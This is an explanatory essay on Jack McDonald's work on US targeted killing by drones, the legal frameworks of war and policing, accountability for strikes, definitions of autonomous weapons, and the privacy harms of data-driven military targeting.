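# Jack McDonald on targeted killing, data-driven targeting and autonomous weapons

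## Who is Jack McDonald, and what does a reader need to know first?

Jack McDonald is a Senior Lecturer in War Studies at King's College London who writes about military technology and the law and ethics of war. Much of his work starts from targeted killing, which is a state's planned killing of a chosen person who is not in its custody. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the United States made this a regular practice, often by firing missiles from remotely piloted aircraft at suspected members of al-Qaeda and its allies in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. McDonald has written two books about that campaign and a third about war in general, and is working towards another on the ethics of data in armed conflict.

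### Posts and policy work

McDonald came to the subject through a doctorate, and then through a research project on new technology and international law funded by Britain's Economic and Social Research Council. In an early post, he was a research associate and teaching fellow at the Centre for Science and Security Studies, according to *Jack McDonald*, his author page at Hurst Publishers. The centre is part of the War Studies department at King's and works on nuclear security, the spread of weapons and security problems created by new technology. His colleagues there included a mathematician, a specialist in American foreign policy and an expert on weapons proliferation in the Middle East.

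He later directed the centre, but no longer does. The heading of King's College London's *Dr Jack McDonald* still calls him director, but the university writes in the biography beneath it that he was "formerly" the director. The biography is recent, since it includes a post at a research centre founded in 2025. The heading is almost certainly out of date, because it also appeared in an earlier edition of the page, where the biography stops at his second book. His term probably began in 2023 or later. King's College London's *King's Centre for Science and Security Studies welcomes new leadership* (2021) names Hassan Elbahtimy and Filippa Lentzos as co-directors, and VeSPoTec's *Dr. Hassan Elbahtimy*, a profile from a research group in Aachen, dates Elbahtimy's directorship to 2021–2023.

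The newer post is at the Leverhulme Centre for Research on Slavery in War, which King's runs with the University of Nottingham. The Leverhulme Trust is funding it for ten years, and the university put its value at £10 million in *New £10m centre to improve understanding of the role of slavery in war* (2025). Maeve Ryan, a historian at King's, directs it. McDonald is one of several co-investigators and co-leads the "Reconceptualising" research strand. According to *Research Strand 1*, by the university's digital laboratory, KDL, people in this strand help to write formal taxonomies and shared vocabularies for "war" and "slavery", which other researchers will use to code their data. McDonald's work on drone strikes also involved working out what a category means before other people sort cases into it.

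McDonald has also taught police, civil servants and armed forces outside the university. According to King's College London, he has done research for the United Nations Mine Action Service, which deals with mines and unexploded bombs; Airwars, which records civilians harmed by air strikes; the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Drones, an informal group of British parliamentarians; and Chatham House, a London foreign policy institute. His policy papers, as listed in an older King's record, include "Ambiguous Warfare", written with Andrew Mumford in 2014 for the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, the British defence ministry's think tank, and "Drones and the European Union", written for Chatham House in 2018.

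### Three books and one question

The first book, *Ethics, Law and Justifying Targeted Killings* (2016), examines the reasons the Obama administration gave for drone strikes and targeted killings. In *Enemies Known and Unknown* (2017), McDonald asked what part law plays in making the larger "transnational armed conflict" with al-Qaeda a war. The term means a war that a state says it is fighting against a non-state group across several countries. In *What is War For?* (2023), he argued that nobody can fully explain the changing character of war without looking at the material and social conditions around it.

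Throughout this work, McDonald asks how law, technology and institutions determine who counts as an enemy. In the preface to the second book, he explains that he came to this question through the debate over drones, in which critics and defenders used the same data to argue about whether targeted killings "work". Critics concluded that the killings were excessive, useless and illegal, while defenders concluded that they were precise, useful and legal. McDonald thinks the data supports either conclusion, depending on how one defines the terms.

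For example, suppose a missile kills six men at a farm where militants meet. An analyst who counts every man of fighting age there as a militant will record six militants and no civilians. A second analyst, who counts only men already identified as fighters, may record one militant and five civilians. They define "militant" differently, so more footage of the farm might not settle their disagreement. McDonald therefore asks who makes these judgements and defines these terms, and why it matters.

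Institutions matter because no soldier works out alone who is a permissible target. In *Information, Privacy, and Just War Theory* (2020), an article on the morality of gathering information in war, McDonald describes producing facts about who is a permissible target as a core part of what military organisations do. By the time a pilot or commander has to choose, other people have collected the intelligence, discarded some of it and labelled the rest.

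In the second book, McDonald studies how American interpretations of the law operate in practice, or, as he puts it, "what happens after the real world gives the ideal world a bloody nose". He did not write it to rule on whether the American strikes were lawful. He says in the preface that he is not advancing a legal standard, and that the parts that bear on policy are observations and warnings.

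### One strike under two sets of rules

The legal ideas behind this work are easiest to follow through one example. A man is driving along a country road in a state where no armies are fighting. Another state's intelligence service believes that he plans attacks for an armed group, and it has an armed aircraft overhead. The legal question is whether it may kill him.

Under the human rights rules that bind police, the answer is almost certainly no. Officers may use lethal force only when nothing less will stop an imminent threat to someone's life, and the driver isn't threatening anyone at this moment. If they suspect him of past crimes or of planning new ones, they must try to arrest him and let a court decide whether he is guilty.

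Arrest is sometimes possible even when the suspect is abroad and well protected. McDonald recounts how, in the 1990s, American intelligence officers and special forces hunted people indicted for war crimes by the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The CIA employed contractors to abduct one of them, a Bosnian Serb police chief called Stevan Todorović, and hand him to NATO troops. The legal basis for the abduction was unclear, but Todorović went before judges and made a plea deal. McDonald points out the irony that these captures also served as practice for seizing al-Qaeda suspects a few years later.

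Soldiers at war work under different rules, set by the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law. It permits them to attack an enemy fighter because he is an enemy fighter, even if he is asleep, retreating or driving home. They do not have to wait until he threatens someone, and on the usual reading they do not have to offer him a chance to surrender. But they may not attack him once he has surrendered or once wounds have put him out of the fight. They may attack even when they know that a bystander will probably die, provided that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

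Killing the driver may therefore be lawful if a war exists, but the same strike on the same evidence is unlawful if one does not. The most widely used test comes from the Yugoslav tribunal, which held in 1995 that an armed conflict exists when states use force against each other, or when there is "protracted armed violence" between a government and an organised armed group. The second half of the test works tolerably well for a civil war with front lines and rebel commanders, but it is much harder to apply to a group whose members are scattered over many countries. One dispute is whether heavy fighting in Afghanistan means that there is also a war on a quiet road in Yemen. American governments have argued that their war with al-Qaeda could extend to its members in other countries. Many lawyers reply that the violence has to reach the threshold in the place where the strike happens, or at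 least have a close connection with it.

The disagreement has continued under several presidents. In *Totalitarian tendencies in drone strikes by states*, which is hostile to the practice, Calhoun (2018) notes that legal scholars have warned that strikes outside areas of active hostilities break international law, while the US government maintains that targeted killing is different from assassination. McDonald treats who "gets to speak" on the definition of armed conflict as central to the American campaign. A state that can get its own definition accepted can largely choose which rules apply to it.

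To use force on another state's territory, a state also normally needs that state's consent, a claim of self-defence or the authority of the UN Security Council. Even if the driver is a fighter in a real war, the strike could still violate the sovereignty of the country he is driving through.

McDonald compares two killings to show how much has changed. In April 1943 American fighter planes shot down the aircraft carrying Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, the commander of Japan's Combined Fleet. In November 2002 a CIA drone killed Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harithi, an al-Qaeda suspect, in a car in Yemen. In both cases the United States targeted a specific man. But nobody doubted in 1943 that the United States and Japan were at war or that an admiral was a combatant, while in 2002 both the existence of a war and the target's status as a combatant were open to argument. McDonald also observes that when Yamamoto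 died there was no United Nations and there were no international criminal prosecutions. By 2002 international courts were trying individuals for how they had fought.

### Distinction, and the trouble with people who wear no uniform

Even if everyone agrees that there is a war and that the law of armed conflict governs a strike, the attackers must obey the rule of distinction, which requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects, never at civilians. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

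In a war against a regular army, enemy soldiers can be identified mainly by their uniforms. In *Information, Privacy, and Just War Theory*, McDonald describes uniforms and markings as self-identification that removes ambiguity for the other side. Fighters in guerrilla wars often go without them and live among civilians, which leaves their opponents with the burden of identifying them. The driver in the example wears no uniform, so the attackers are more likely to have an informant's tip, some telephone records, and a few weeks of video of where he goes and whom he meets.

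People choosing whom to strike can go wrong in two ways. The man they target may be somebody else, perhaps a cousin who borrowed the suspect's phone. Or he may be the person they think he is and still be a civilian in law. Whether a man who cooks for an armed group or lends it money counts as a fighter depends on the definition used. Under 2009 guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, only members whose continuing job is to take part in combat count. The United States uses a broader definition. Better cameras will help with the first kind of mistake but do little for the second, because images can't show which definition to use.

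### Drones and autonomous weapons

The aircraft in the example is a drone, which a crew flies from a distance with no one on board. Drones carry cameras and sometimes weapons. The best known is the Predator, made by the American company General Atomics. McDonald, drawing on Richard Whittle's history of the Predator, shows that it did not begin as a weapon. The United States first sent Predators to Bosnia in 1995, unarmed. They could produce continuous video, but the military's analysts were used to still pictures and could not process it. During NATO's war over Kosovo in 1999, operators tried out lasers on drones to guide strikes by other aircraft. The United States did not test firing a missile from a Predator until February 2001.

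McDonald thinks the missile is in some ways less important than the near-instant sharing of pictures and intelligence, which let people thousands of miles away watch the same road as the crew. A dozen people, some of them lawyers, may be watching the driver. An improvised link first let generals in the Pentagon see a battlefield in real time, and this eventually led to what he calls a "complex legal bureaucracy" for routinely tracking and killing enemies.

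A drone of this kind is not an autonomous weapon, though people often speak of the two together. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The definition goes back at least to 2012, when Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, used nearly the same words in its report *Losing Humanity*. The report also cited predictions by some military and robotics experts that such weapons could arrive within 20 to 30 years. Three days after it appeared, the US Department of Defense issued a directive on the subject. Robots were already common in armed forces when Robohub discussed the report in an article also titled *Losing Humanity* (2012), which stressed that a human operator authorised every strike they carried out. ICRAC's *The rational approach to the inhumanity of automating death by machines*, a short notice from a group that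 campaigns for limits on military robots, also covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further intervention after launch.

Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on who or what chooses the target, not on whether there is a pilot in the cockpit or a computer doing the flying. If the crew in the example put the drone on autopilot for six hours and then fired at the car themselves, they used an ordinary remotely piloted weapon. If they released a missile over the valley with instructions to find and destroy any vehicle of a certain type, and it selected this car, the weapon was autonomous, even though people had built it, set its limits and released it.

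Software can also help select a target much earlier. A program might search telephone and travel records and put the driver near the top of a list of suspects. A pilot then looks at the screen and fires. That weapon is not autonomous by the definition above, because a person made the final choice, but the pilot may know very little about the driver apart from his place on the list.

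## When does McDonald think a targeted killing can be justified?

McDonald thinks that a state can defend a targeted killing only as an act of war, and only if someone is answerable for the death. He reached this view in his first book by examining the Obama administration's case for its drone strikes. In his second book he examined the war itself, which many lawyers say does not exist.

### The campaign and the case for it

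The United States carried out 57 drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia under President George W. Bush and 563 under Barack Obama, as Bachman and Holland report in *Lethal sterility* (2019). They cite estimates by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London newsroom, that the Obama strikes killed between 2,906 and 4,666 people, including 380 to 801 civilians. Of the 373 strikes in Pakistan, 305 had taken place by the end of 2012. These figures exclude Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. In July 2016 the Obama administration published its own count of 64 to 116 non-combatant deaths in 473 strikes up to the end of 2015.

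Ronald Reagan had signed an order in 1981 that banned assassination. O'Connell, an American international lawyer and an early critic of the strikes, describes in *The Right to Life in War and Peace* how later presidents worked around it. Bill Clinton authorised the CIA to kill Osama bin Laden in 1998, and Bush then issued a finding that a CIA killing would not breach Reagan's order if the president had approved it. O'Connell regards "targeted killing" as a more respectable name for assassination.

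Between 2010 and 2013 Obama and his officials defended the strikes in six major speeches, mostly at legal venues. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2010 that the United States was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda, the Taliban and "associated forces", and that it could also use force in self-defence. In 2012 John Brennan, Obama's counter-terrorism adviser, spoke openly about killing members of al-Qaeda "beyond hot battlefields like Afghanistan". He compared the strikes to surgery that removes a "cancerous tumor" and spares the tissue around it. Bachman and Holland argue that such language turned the dead into objects and made killing sound like routine administration. McDonald also calls the campaign bureaucratic, but he is describing how officials chose and killed people as well as how they talked about it.

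### A defence that needs a war

In *Ethics, Law and Justifying Targeted Killings* (2016), McDonald asks whether the administration's defence of its targeted killings was coherent or hypocritical. Among its critics, international lawyers asked whether the strikes broke treaties or violated sovereignty. Constitutional lawyers asked how a president could kill an American citizen without a trial. Just war theorists, who study when war is moral, asked whether the people killed had done anything that made them liable to attack.

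An official could answer each group well and still contradict himself. Suppose he tells the international lawyers that members of al-Qaeda are enemy fighters whom the United States may kill at any time, then tells the public that it kills only people who are about to attack and can't be arrested. The second standard is close to a rule for police. Both statements could be sincere, since a government may adopt a stricter policy than the law of war requires, but his listeners would need to know which rule applies when the two conflict.

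McDonald therefore works out which moral principles each defence has to rely on and compares them across the disciplines. He does not try to settle the debates in international law, constitutional law or just war theory on their own terms. He concludes that targeted killings are defensible only as acts of war.

The alternative justifications, policing and self-defence, are inadequate. Police may kill only as a last resort against an imminent threat, which hardly describes a killing that officials have planned for weeks. Self-defence might allow an American aircraft to enter Yemen's airspace, but on most readings it does not determine which people on the ground the crew may kill, although a few American lawyers have argued that it does.

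The constitutional defence also depends on there being a war. Anwar al-Awlaki was an American preacher living in Yemen who, American officials said, had begun planning attacks for al-Qaeda. O'Connell recounts how al-Awlaki's father asked an American court to forbid the government from killing him. The court ruled that the father had no standing to sue. A strike killed al-Awlaki in September 2011, and two weeks later another killed his 16-year-old son at a restaurant. In March 2012 the attorney general, Eric Holder, argued that the constitutional right to due process does not always mean a right to go before a court. No court had convicted al-Awlaki, so the argument is plausible only if he was an enemy in a war, as an American who had joined the German army in 1944 would have been.

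McDonald's conclusion is conditional. Anyone who accepts it and believes there was no war in Yemen must conclude that the strikes there were indefensible.

### Who answers for the dead

McDonald's defence of targeted killing requires a war, but it also draws on accountability and responsibility. The law of armed conflict already connects permission to kill with responsibility. A soldier who kills an enemy fighter in battle is not a murderer, but he belongs to an organisation with ranks, discipline and courts. Under the 1949 Geneva Convention on prisoners of war, members of an irregular force qualify as prisoners of war only if, among other conditions, they have a commander who is responsible for them.

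This matters most for pattern-of-life targeting, which means attacking people because their observed behaviour suggests they are fighters, often without knowing their names. American officials called the attacks "signature strikes", and O'Connell dates the practice to 2008. McDonald argues that the Obama administration's defence does not cover such killings by the CIA. The armed forces could use the same targeting, however, because they have different standards and mechanisms for assigning responsibility.

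Responsibility is especially important when the attackers don't know their targets' names. If they aimed at a particular man, an investigator can find out afterwards whether they killed him. If they fired at six strangers because the group behaved like fighters, the investigator may have little to examine except that judgement, so it matters who made it and whether that person can be called to account. This helps explain why the same strike on the same men, based on the same video, would be defensible if an air force officer ordered it and indefensible if a CIA officer did, even though the men's families would see no difference.

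In the armed forces, a commander approves the strike with advice from military lawyers, and a court martial can try anyone who breaks the law of armed conflict. CIA officers are civilians and normally outside that system. They answer to their superiors, an inspector general and congressional committees that do much of their work in secret. American criminal law applies to them too, but a prosecutor would have to build a case around an operation the government may refuse to acknowledge.

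A CIA strike in Pakistan in January 2015 shows how weak pattern-of-life evidence can be and how hard it is to account for strikes that rely on it. The strike killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. The US had watched the compound for hundreds of hours without learning that they were inside. Three months later Obama publicly apologised and took responsibility, which was more than the families of Pakistani victims usually received.

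McDonald's distinction would mean little if military strikes were just as secret and just as rarely punished. Some were at least as secret. In December 2009 an American cruise missile struck al-Majala in southern Yemen, and a Yemeni parliamentary inquiry counted 41 dead civilians. Yemen's government said that its own forces had carried out the attack, and Washington did not correct this claim. According to O'Connell, Yemen's president, Ali Abdullah Saleh, wanted to be able to deny American involvement, so he preferred cruise missiles and piloted jets to drones, which Yemen did not have.

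The military's record is a little better where it has investigated openly. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Although this was not a targeted killing, it fell under the same disciplinary system. The military published a long, redacted report on who had known what. It disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges. No CIA drone strike has led to a comparable public report, so McDonald is right that the organisations differ.

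But the difference between the military and the CIA has to exist in practice. If commanders know that nobody will investigate them, the military's pattern-of-life strikes fail for the same reason as the CIA's. McDonald claims that the military *could* use this targeting, and his claim is strongest if it depends on the military actually tracing its decisions and acting on what it finds. Al-Majala does not meet that condition. A military that did meet it might still kill on poor evidence, since punishing an officer after a bad strike does not help the people it hit.

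### Why a lawful war can be so deadly

McDonald wrote the second book during Obama's second term, and it starts from a puzzle. In his first major speech on national security, Obama announced that he would close the Guantánamo Bay prison and repeated the ban on torture. He then oversaw a steep rise in targeted killings. McDonald argues that applying existing legal standards to a transnational war partly explains this. In his view, Obama's adherence to the rule of law produced a level of settled violence that was in some ways more disturbing than the excesses of the Bush years.

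The trouble arises because al-Qaeda is not tied to territory as a state is. When France and Prussia went to war in 1870, neither acquired a right to kill people in distant countries. Neutrality and the cost of sending forces across the world kept that war contained. But if the United States is in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda, the American government can claim a right to use military force against its members wherever it finds them. Al-Qaeda also has no capital to capture, and the law of armed conflict sets no upper limit on the number of enemy fighters a state may kill. McDonald argues that legal concepts permit a war of attrition against al-Qaeda and also limit the means of fighting it, and that targeted killing is the result.

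McDonald shows how closely law and violence are connected by comparing what presidents say with what their lawyers write. Presidents talk about "war", while their lawyers write memos about an "armed conflict", the term that determines which rules apply. The lawyers must sign off before anyone fires.

McDonald also insists that the Americans showed restraint. Before the 2011 raid that killed bin Laden, officials considered having a B-2 bomber drop a 500-pound bomb on the compound. They apparently rejected the idea because it might not work and they wanted proof of his death. McDonald notes that a B-2 can carry 40,000 pounds of bombs, so the Americans could have made sure of killing him if they had cared less about everyone nearby. The example is weaker than he suggests, because a larger bombardment would have made proof even harder to obtain, but his general point is sound. He uses "precision"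 to mean choosing methods that minimize civilian deaths, and he accepts that many civilians still died, citing an estimate of 488 to 1,073 between 2002 and 2015.

Law explains the form of this campaign better than its growth. Bush also claimed to be at war with al-Qaeda, but he launched about a tenth as many strikes as Obama. Strikes in Pakistan then fell after 2012, although Obama still claimed to be fighting the same war, so something besides the legal claim must have changed. Bachman and Holland attribute much of the rise to Obama's cautious foreign policy and to drones putting no American lives at risk. McDonald presents law as only a partial explanation, so his account is compatible with both causes.

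Other readers doubt that the United States was trying to follow international law at all. *Transnational war and international law*, a post on the blog Geographical Imaginations, praises the book for attending to how law and violence are entangled, but questions whether the United States really upholds international law as it claims. It cites the historian Patrick Hagopian, who argued that the United States enforces rules on others while reserving the right to exempt itself. A still more cynical view is that officials wanted the legal memos mainly as protection against prosecution. McDonald's account is compatible with either criticism, because it requires American officials to act only when their own lawyers say they may, and they could do that for selfish reasons and with a bad reading of the law.

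### War against individuals

Defenders of targeted killing often say it is nothing new. John Yoo, formerly a Justice Department lawyer under Bush, cited the killing of Admiral Yamamoto in 1943 as a precedent. McDonald replies that Yamamoto's death was an exception in a war of fleets and island landings. The American naval commander in the Pacific checked with Washington before ordering it, and by one account the secretary of the navy asked leading churchmen whether killing enemy leaders was moral. Al-Harithi, by contrast, was one name on a CIA list of people to kill or capture. After the Taliban lost power in Afghanistan, hunting individuals became the main way of fighting al-Qaeda. Israel had used similar methods, but on a much smaller scale abroad.

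McDonald describes this as "individuated warfare", in which attackers pick out the members of a network from the society they live in. He distinguishes knowing who a person is from identifying him as a lawful target, since a man's name does not show whether he is a fighter.

For that reason, McDonald thinks people perhaps overstate the difference between signature strikes and "personality strikes", which target known individuals. In both, officials try to fit imperfect information into legal categories that are perfect only in theory. For example, a crew may have a suspect's name and a telephone number that analysts believe is his. If the crew fires at whoever is carrying the telephone, it is relying on an inference, much as it would be if it fired at a stranger who had visited a training camp. This fits the first book, where McDonald was more concerned with which organisation did the killing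 than with whether it knew the target's name.

Still, naming a target can help people outside the government challenge the decision. Al-Awlaki's father lost his case, but he was able to bring it because he had learned that his son was on a list. Nobody can bring such a case for an unnamed target chosen by a pattern of behaviour. McDonald kept working on how to classify these attacks, and King's College London lists his 2019 chapter "Decapitation, Repression, or Cauterisation? The problem of categorising targeted strikes". In writing on counter-terrorism, "decapitation" means killing a group's leaders in the hope of crippling it.

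McDonald identifies another harm that body counts don't measure. Civilians in a war use what they know to protect themselves. A family may leave town when an army approaches, or stay away from a barracks. In a war of targeted killings, they have far less information. They may not know that a neighbour is on a list, or which habits make a group of men look like militants to an analyst thousands of miles away. McDonald argues that this substantially reduces civilians' ability to protect themselves, and that it remains a serious problem however hard the Americans try to avoid hitting them. The argument is strong because more accurate missiles would not solve the problem. Constant surveillance may also be a moral harm in itself.

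America's allies have had trouble with these killings too. McDonald distinguishes cosmopolitanism, the idea that all humans belong to one political community with shared values, from pluralism, which accepts that states may live by different values. He argues that America's war is compatible only with a pluralist version of liberalism, and he links this to how the United States interprets its human rights obligations. The American government has long held that its main human rights treaty does not bind it outside its territory, while European courts have applied their convention to some military operations abroad. Yet Britain also began killing its own citizens this way in August 2015, when a British drone in Syria killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State. McDonald observes that Britain and the United States face different problems in accounting for their actions against Islamic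 State, and that fighting so closely together may make those problems worse.

### Is there a war at all?

The most serious objection is that the war with al-Qaeda, as the American government describes it, does not exist in law. In 2010 Philip Alston, the United Nations investigator on unlawful killings, reported that targeted killing by drone outside an armed conflict was "almost never likely to be legal". O'Connell argues that fighters may kill one another freely only within zones of armed conflict, and that in 2012 the United States was fighting in only one, Afghanistan. Outside such zones, the police rules apply. International law does not recognise the distinction between "hot" and "cold" battlefields that Brennan's phrase implied.

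O'Connell is as critical of Obama's version of the war as of Bush's. As a candidate, Obama had criticised a "global war on terror" without limits in time or space. His lawyers then replaced the war on terrorism with a war on particular terrorist groups, but O'Connell finds it hard to imagine all such groups ending. She also points out that Obama was apparently not going to order drone strikes in Britain or Germany. She concludes that his lawyers were really claiming a right to kill people in countries with weak governments.

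The administration had a partial answer to that last point. A state needs a separate justification for using force abroad, and this is easier to find where the local government consents or cannot act. A strike in Hamburg would be harder to justify because Germany can arrest a suspect there. This explains why the strikes happened in Yemen and not in Germany, but it doesn't answer O'Connell's main question, which is whether there was a war in Yemen at all.

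McDonald's practical reply is that American officials were already killing people in the belief that they were fighting such a war, so scholars need to understand how that belief works, whether or not critics accept that such a war is possible. His theoretical reply is that war is a social construction, meaning that people's shared rules and beliefs help to make some violence count as war. This conflicts with the idea that lawyers can use objective criteria to establish whether an armed conflict exists. After the wars in Yugoslavia, which involved militias and criminal groups that did not fit the usual categories, a war between a state and a terrorist network seemed less far-fetched. A reviewer in *Parameters*, the US Army War College's journal, called McDonald's book "balanced" and "constructivist", the academic term for this approach.

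These replies explain why the argument never seems to end, but they do not refute O'Connell. She knows what the government believes but argues that the belief gives it no right to kill. The constructivist reply is also dangerous, because customary international law develops from both what states do and what they say the law allows. Bachman and Holland warn that a powerful state can therefore help to rewrite the law by carrying out hundreds of strikes and having its officials defend them in speeches, and that the people of poorer countries have little say. McDonald sees this problem, since he keeps asking who gets to define armed conflict, but he declines to propose a legal standard of his own.

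That is a problem for McDonald's first book. If targeted killings are defensible only as acts of war, and O'Connell is right about where the war was, most of the strikes outside Afghanistan fail his own test, whichever organisation carried them out. The most likely exceptions are strikes in Pakistan's border region, where Taliban fighters crossed to and from Afghanistan and Pakistan's army was itself fighting militants. Some of these might count as part of an ordinary armed conflict, even if there was no transnational one. That is much harder to argue for the 2002 strike on a car on a desert road in Yemen.

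## What does McDonald think is wrong with the way armies gather data on targets?

Even in a war that everyone recognises, soldiers have to find out whom they may attack. In *Information, Privacy, and Just War Theory* (2020), McDonald argues that gathering this information can itself wrong people. Philosophers of war often ask how much a soldier must know before firing, but he complains that they rarely ask how the army came to know it.

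### Knowledge that somebody else collected

McDonald starts from a duty to know, which he illustrates with an example from the philosopher Holly Smith. A military leader's lieutenants recommend bombing a compound that might house enemy soldiers. The leader must first investigate whether the soldiers are there and whether innocent civilians are too. But the leader has to rely on information that other people have collected, and McDonald points out that no individual in a war can check the whole process that produced it.

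Gathering data on targets often involves spying on civilians. When fighters live among the population, armies turn to data-driven targeting, which means using large data sets and software to find, identify or rank people and objects to attack. Most of the people in the data are not fighters. For example, "person reidentification" software can follow one man through several video feeds in which everyone was initially anonymous. To pick him out, it has to process everyone else who walked past the cameras.

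McDonald calls the resulting wrongs privacy harms. Following the legal scholar Daniel Solove, he includes collecting information about people, processing it, spreading it and intruding on their lives. An army might do all four before anyone fires a shot, by copying a town's telephone records, matching them to video, sharing the results with an ally and then searching a house at night.

McDonald argues that the killing depends on the copying of telephone records. If a commander may bomb the compound only after learning who is inside, and can learn this only by violating the neighbours' privacy, then a moral judgement of the bombing should include that violation. McDonald does not claim that copying a telephone record is as bad as firing a missile.

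### More information, and who pays for it

In peacetime, people who worry about privacy usually want the state to collect no more information than it needs. McDonald finds the opposite attitude in writing about war, and calls it the "maximal" preference. It combines a duty to work out the likely results of a dangerous act with a duty to reduce uncertainty as far as possible before acting. If collecting information harms nobody, there is never a moral reason to stop collecting it.

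Once surveillance counts as a harm, armies face what McDonald calls a "privacy/targeting trade-off". If they spy less, they may kill more people by mistake or expose their own soldiers to more danger.

An invented example, not McDonald's, shows how this could work. Suppose 100 fighters live among 1,000,000 people. Software finds 99 of the fighters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, or about 1,000 civilians. About one person in eleven on the software's list is a fighter. The army then collects much more data on the whole population, and the rate of wrong flags falls to 0.01%. The list now contains the same 99 fighters and about 100 civilians. If the army attacked everyone on it, the extra surveillance would have saved about 900 civilians.

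All 999,900 civilians lose privacy as a result, including the vast majority whom the software would never have flagged. The army might read their messages or record their journeys. In return, each civilian's chance of being wrongly flagged falls from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. If a flag means a missile, most of them might well accept that trade, but the army decides for them without asking. The army also benefits, because it wastes fewer missiles.

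Cutting the rate again, to 0.001%, would spare only about 90 more civilians and might require as large an intrusion as the previous cut, but someone with the maximal preference would still want to make it.

McDonald accepts that even a traditional theory of just war would probably permit a wide range of privacy violations. He wants theorists to take the harm of these violations into account, which is a modest and reasonable demand. But the trade-off he describes leaves out the option of attacking fewer people. An army that says it must watch everybody to avoid killing the wrong people has usually assumed that it will keep killing at the same rate. In the example, an army that refused to fire at anyone on the basis of a flag alone could have spared the 1,000 civilians without more surveillance, although some fighters would have escaped.

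### Data that outlasts its purpose

Two real cases in the article concern what happens to information after it is collected. From at least 2007, the American-led coalition in Iraq gathered biometric data, such as fingerprints and eye scans, to identify and track insurgents. That July, campaign groups wrote to the American defence secretary, Robert Gates, alleging that the programme violated international privacy standards. The US Army recognised that the database could become a "hit list" if one side in Iraq's sectarian conflict got hold of it. The United States nevertheless kept the data when its forces left in 2011, which led to a dispute over who owned it. McDonald cites a *WIRED* report from that year that said the database covered 3 million Iraqis.

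McDonald explains the problem with this using the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of "contextual integrity". Each setting in which people share information has its own norms about what may be recorded and who may receive it. A patient who describes her symptoms to a doctor does not expect her employer to hear about them. McDonald thinks military necessity can justify breaking such norms during a war. When the war ends, the necessity fades, and keeping the data may do more harm than good.

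McDonald suggests that just war theory's division into going to war, fighting it and making peace could help to judge when armies may collect and keep data. This division may be too neat, since Miller argues in *Rethinking the Just Intelligence Theory of National Security Intelligence Collection and Analysis* that the distinction between starting a war and fighting it does not transfer well to intelligence work. Spies also work in peacetime, so it is hard to say when the war a database was built for is over. American troops were back in Iraq by 2014, for example, and an officer could have used their return to justify having kept the fingerprints.

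In the other case, the Syrian government and Russia asked the United Nations for the coordinates of healthcare facilities in Syria, supposedly so that their forces could avoid hitting them. The UN handed them over, although there were already good grounds for accusing both governments of deliberately attacking hospitals in rebel areas. Taking part was voluntary, but relief groups reported heavy pressure from donors and UN officials. Many facilities came under attack. A UN inquiry later found it "highly probable" that the Syrian government or its allies had carried out air strikes on some of them.

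This evidence does not show that anyone used the coordinates to aim. Hospitals are hard to hide, and the attackers may already have known where they were. The case supports only the claim that relief workers gave up information for one purpose and could not control whether an army used it for the opposite one. McDonald has the same worry about aid agencies that require biometric data from people before helping them.

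### What privacy does to two theories of war

McDonald also uses privacy to argue against "revisionists", philosophers who have tried to rebuild just war theory. The traditional view, which Michael Walzer set out in 1977, is that soldiers on both sides may kill one another, whatever they are fighting for, but may not target civilians. Revisionists reject much of this. Many of them accept reductivism, the view that the same moral principles govern war and peace, so that killing a soldier needs the same kind of justification as killing a mugger. Many also accept individualism, which Lazar's *Just War Theory* (2017), a survey of the debate, divides into the claims that only individuals act in war and that only individuals matter morally.

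In *The Ethics of Killing in War*, McMahan (2004) gives a reductivist account, on which people become legitimate targets by being morally responsible for an unjust threat. McDonald replies that this cannot explain why an army may spy on civilians, who mostly threaten nobody. The army watches them because it does not yet know who is dangerous.

He adds that, at home, a government weighs its citizens' privacy against their own security, and they can often challenge it in court. In a foreign war, it weighs other people's privacy against its own side's security, and those people have no chance to challenge it. McDonald concludes that the justification for wartime surveillance has to refer to the war itself. A traditionalist could say that the surveillance is necessary for winning, that the harm to civilians is a side effect, or even that fighters who hide in a crowd are using the crowd as "informational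 human shields".

McMahan's side can make the good reply that it is sometimes permissible to harm a person who has done nothing to lose her rights, because the alternative is far worse. Philosophers call this a lesser-evil justification. McMahan says that you may inflict lesser harms on an innocent bystander to save your life, even where you may not kill her. Reading a villager's messages to prevent a massacre could be permissible for the same reason.

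This reasoning also works in peacetime. During an epidemic, officials may collect data on healthy people who have done nothing wrong. King (2024), in *Digital Targeting*, studies both the British Army's help with mass COVID testing in Liverpool and American help in finding Russian targets in Ukraine as cases of armed forces using data and AI to find what they were looking for. These purposes are very different, but a reductivist can apply one principle to both and get different answers because the facts differ.

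Another possible reply is that some civilians are liable to surveillance. McMahan thinks that voters and taxpayers in a country fighting an unjust war might be liable to certain economic sanctions, though hardly ever to military attack, so perhaps they are also liable to having their telephones tapped. But this reply does not cover children or people who opposed the war, and McMahan says that soldiers should generally presume civilians innocent because they can't tell who is responsible. The lesser-evil reply is better because it works even if everyone under surveillance is innocent.

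It also weakens McDonald's point about one-sided decisions. Governments spy on foreigners in peacetime, and he acknowledges that foreigners usually have no way to object. So the difference he describes is as much between citizens and foreigners as between peace and war. A reductivist can also say that it is often wrong to decide for other people without hearing them, and that a theory of war should not make this look acceptable.

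In one respect, McMahan's theory better explains what civilians might object to. He thinks soldiers without a just cause have almost no legitimate targets, so they would have little justification for spying on a village to find some. On the traditional view, both armies may spy on it. An Iraqi who thought the 2003 invasion unjust would probably prefer McMahan's view.

McDonald's argument against individualism is stronger. A pilot's decision may depend on data that thousands of people and automatic sensors gathered over years, and it is practically impossible to link a particular intrusion to a particular strike. The organisation decides what to collect and how long to keep it, and no single analyst could have deleted the Iraqi database. Lazar is unsure whether groups act in any way beyond what their members do, but he thinks some duties apply mainly to what people do together, such as the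 duty to minimise a war's total harm. A duty to limit surveillance could be another.

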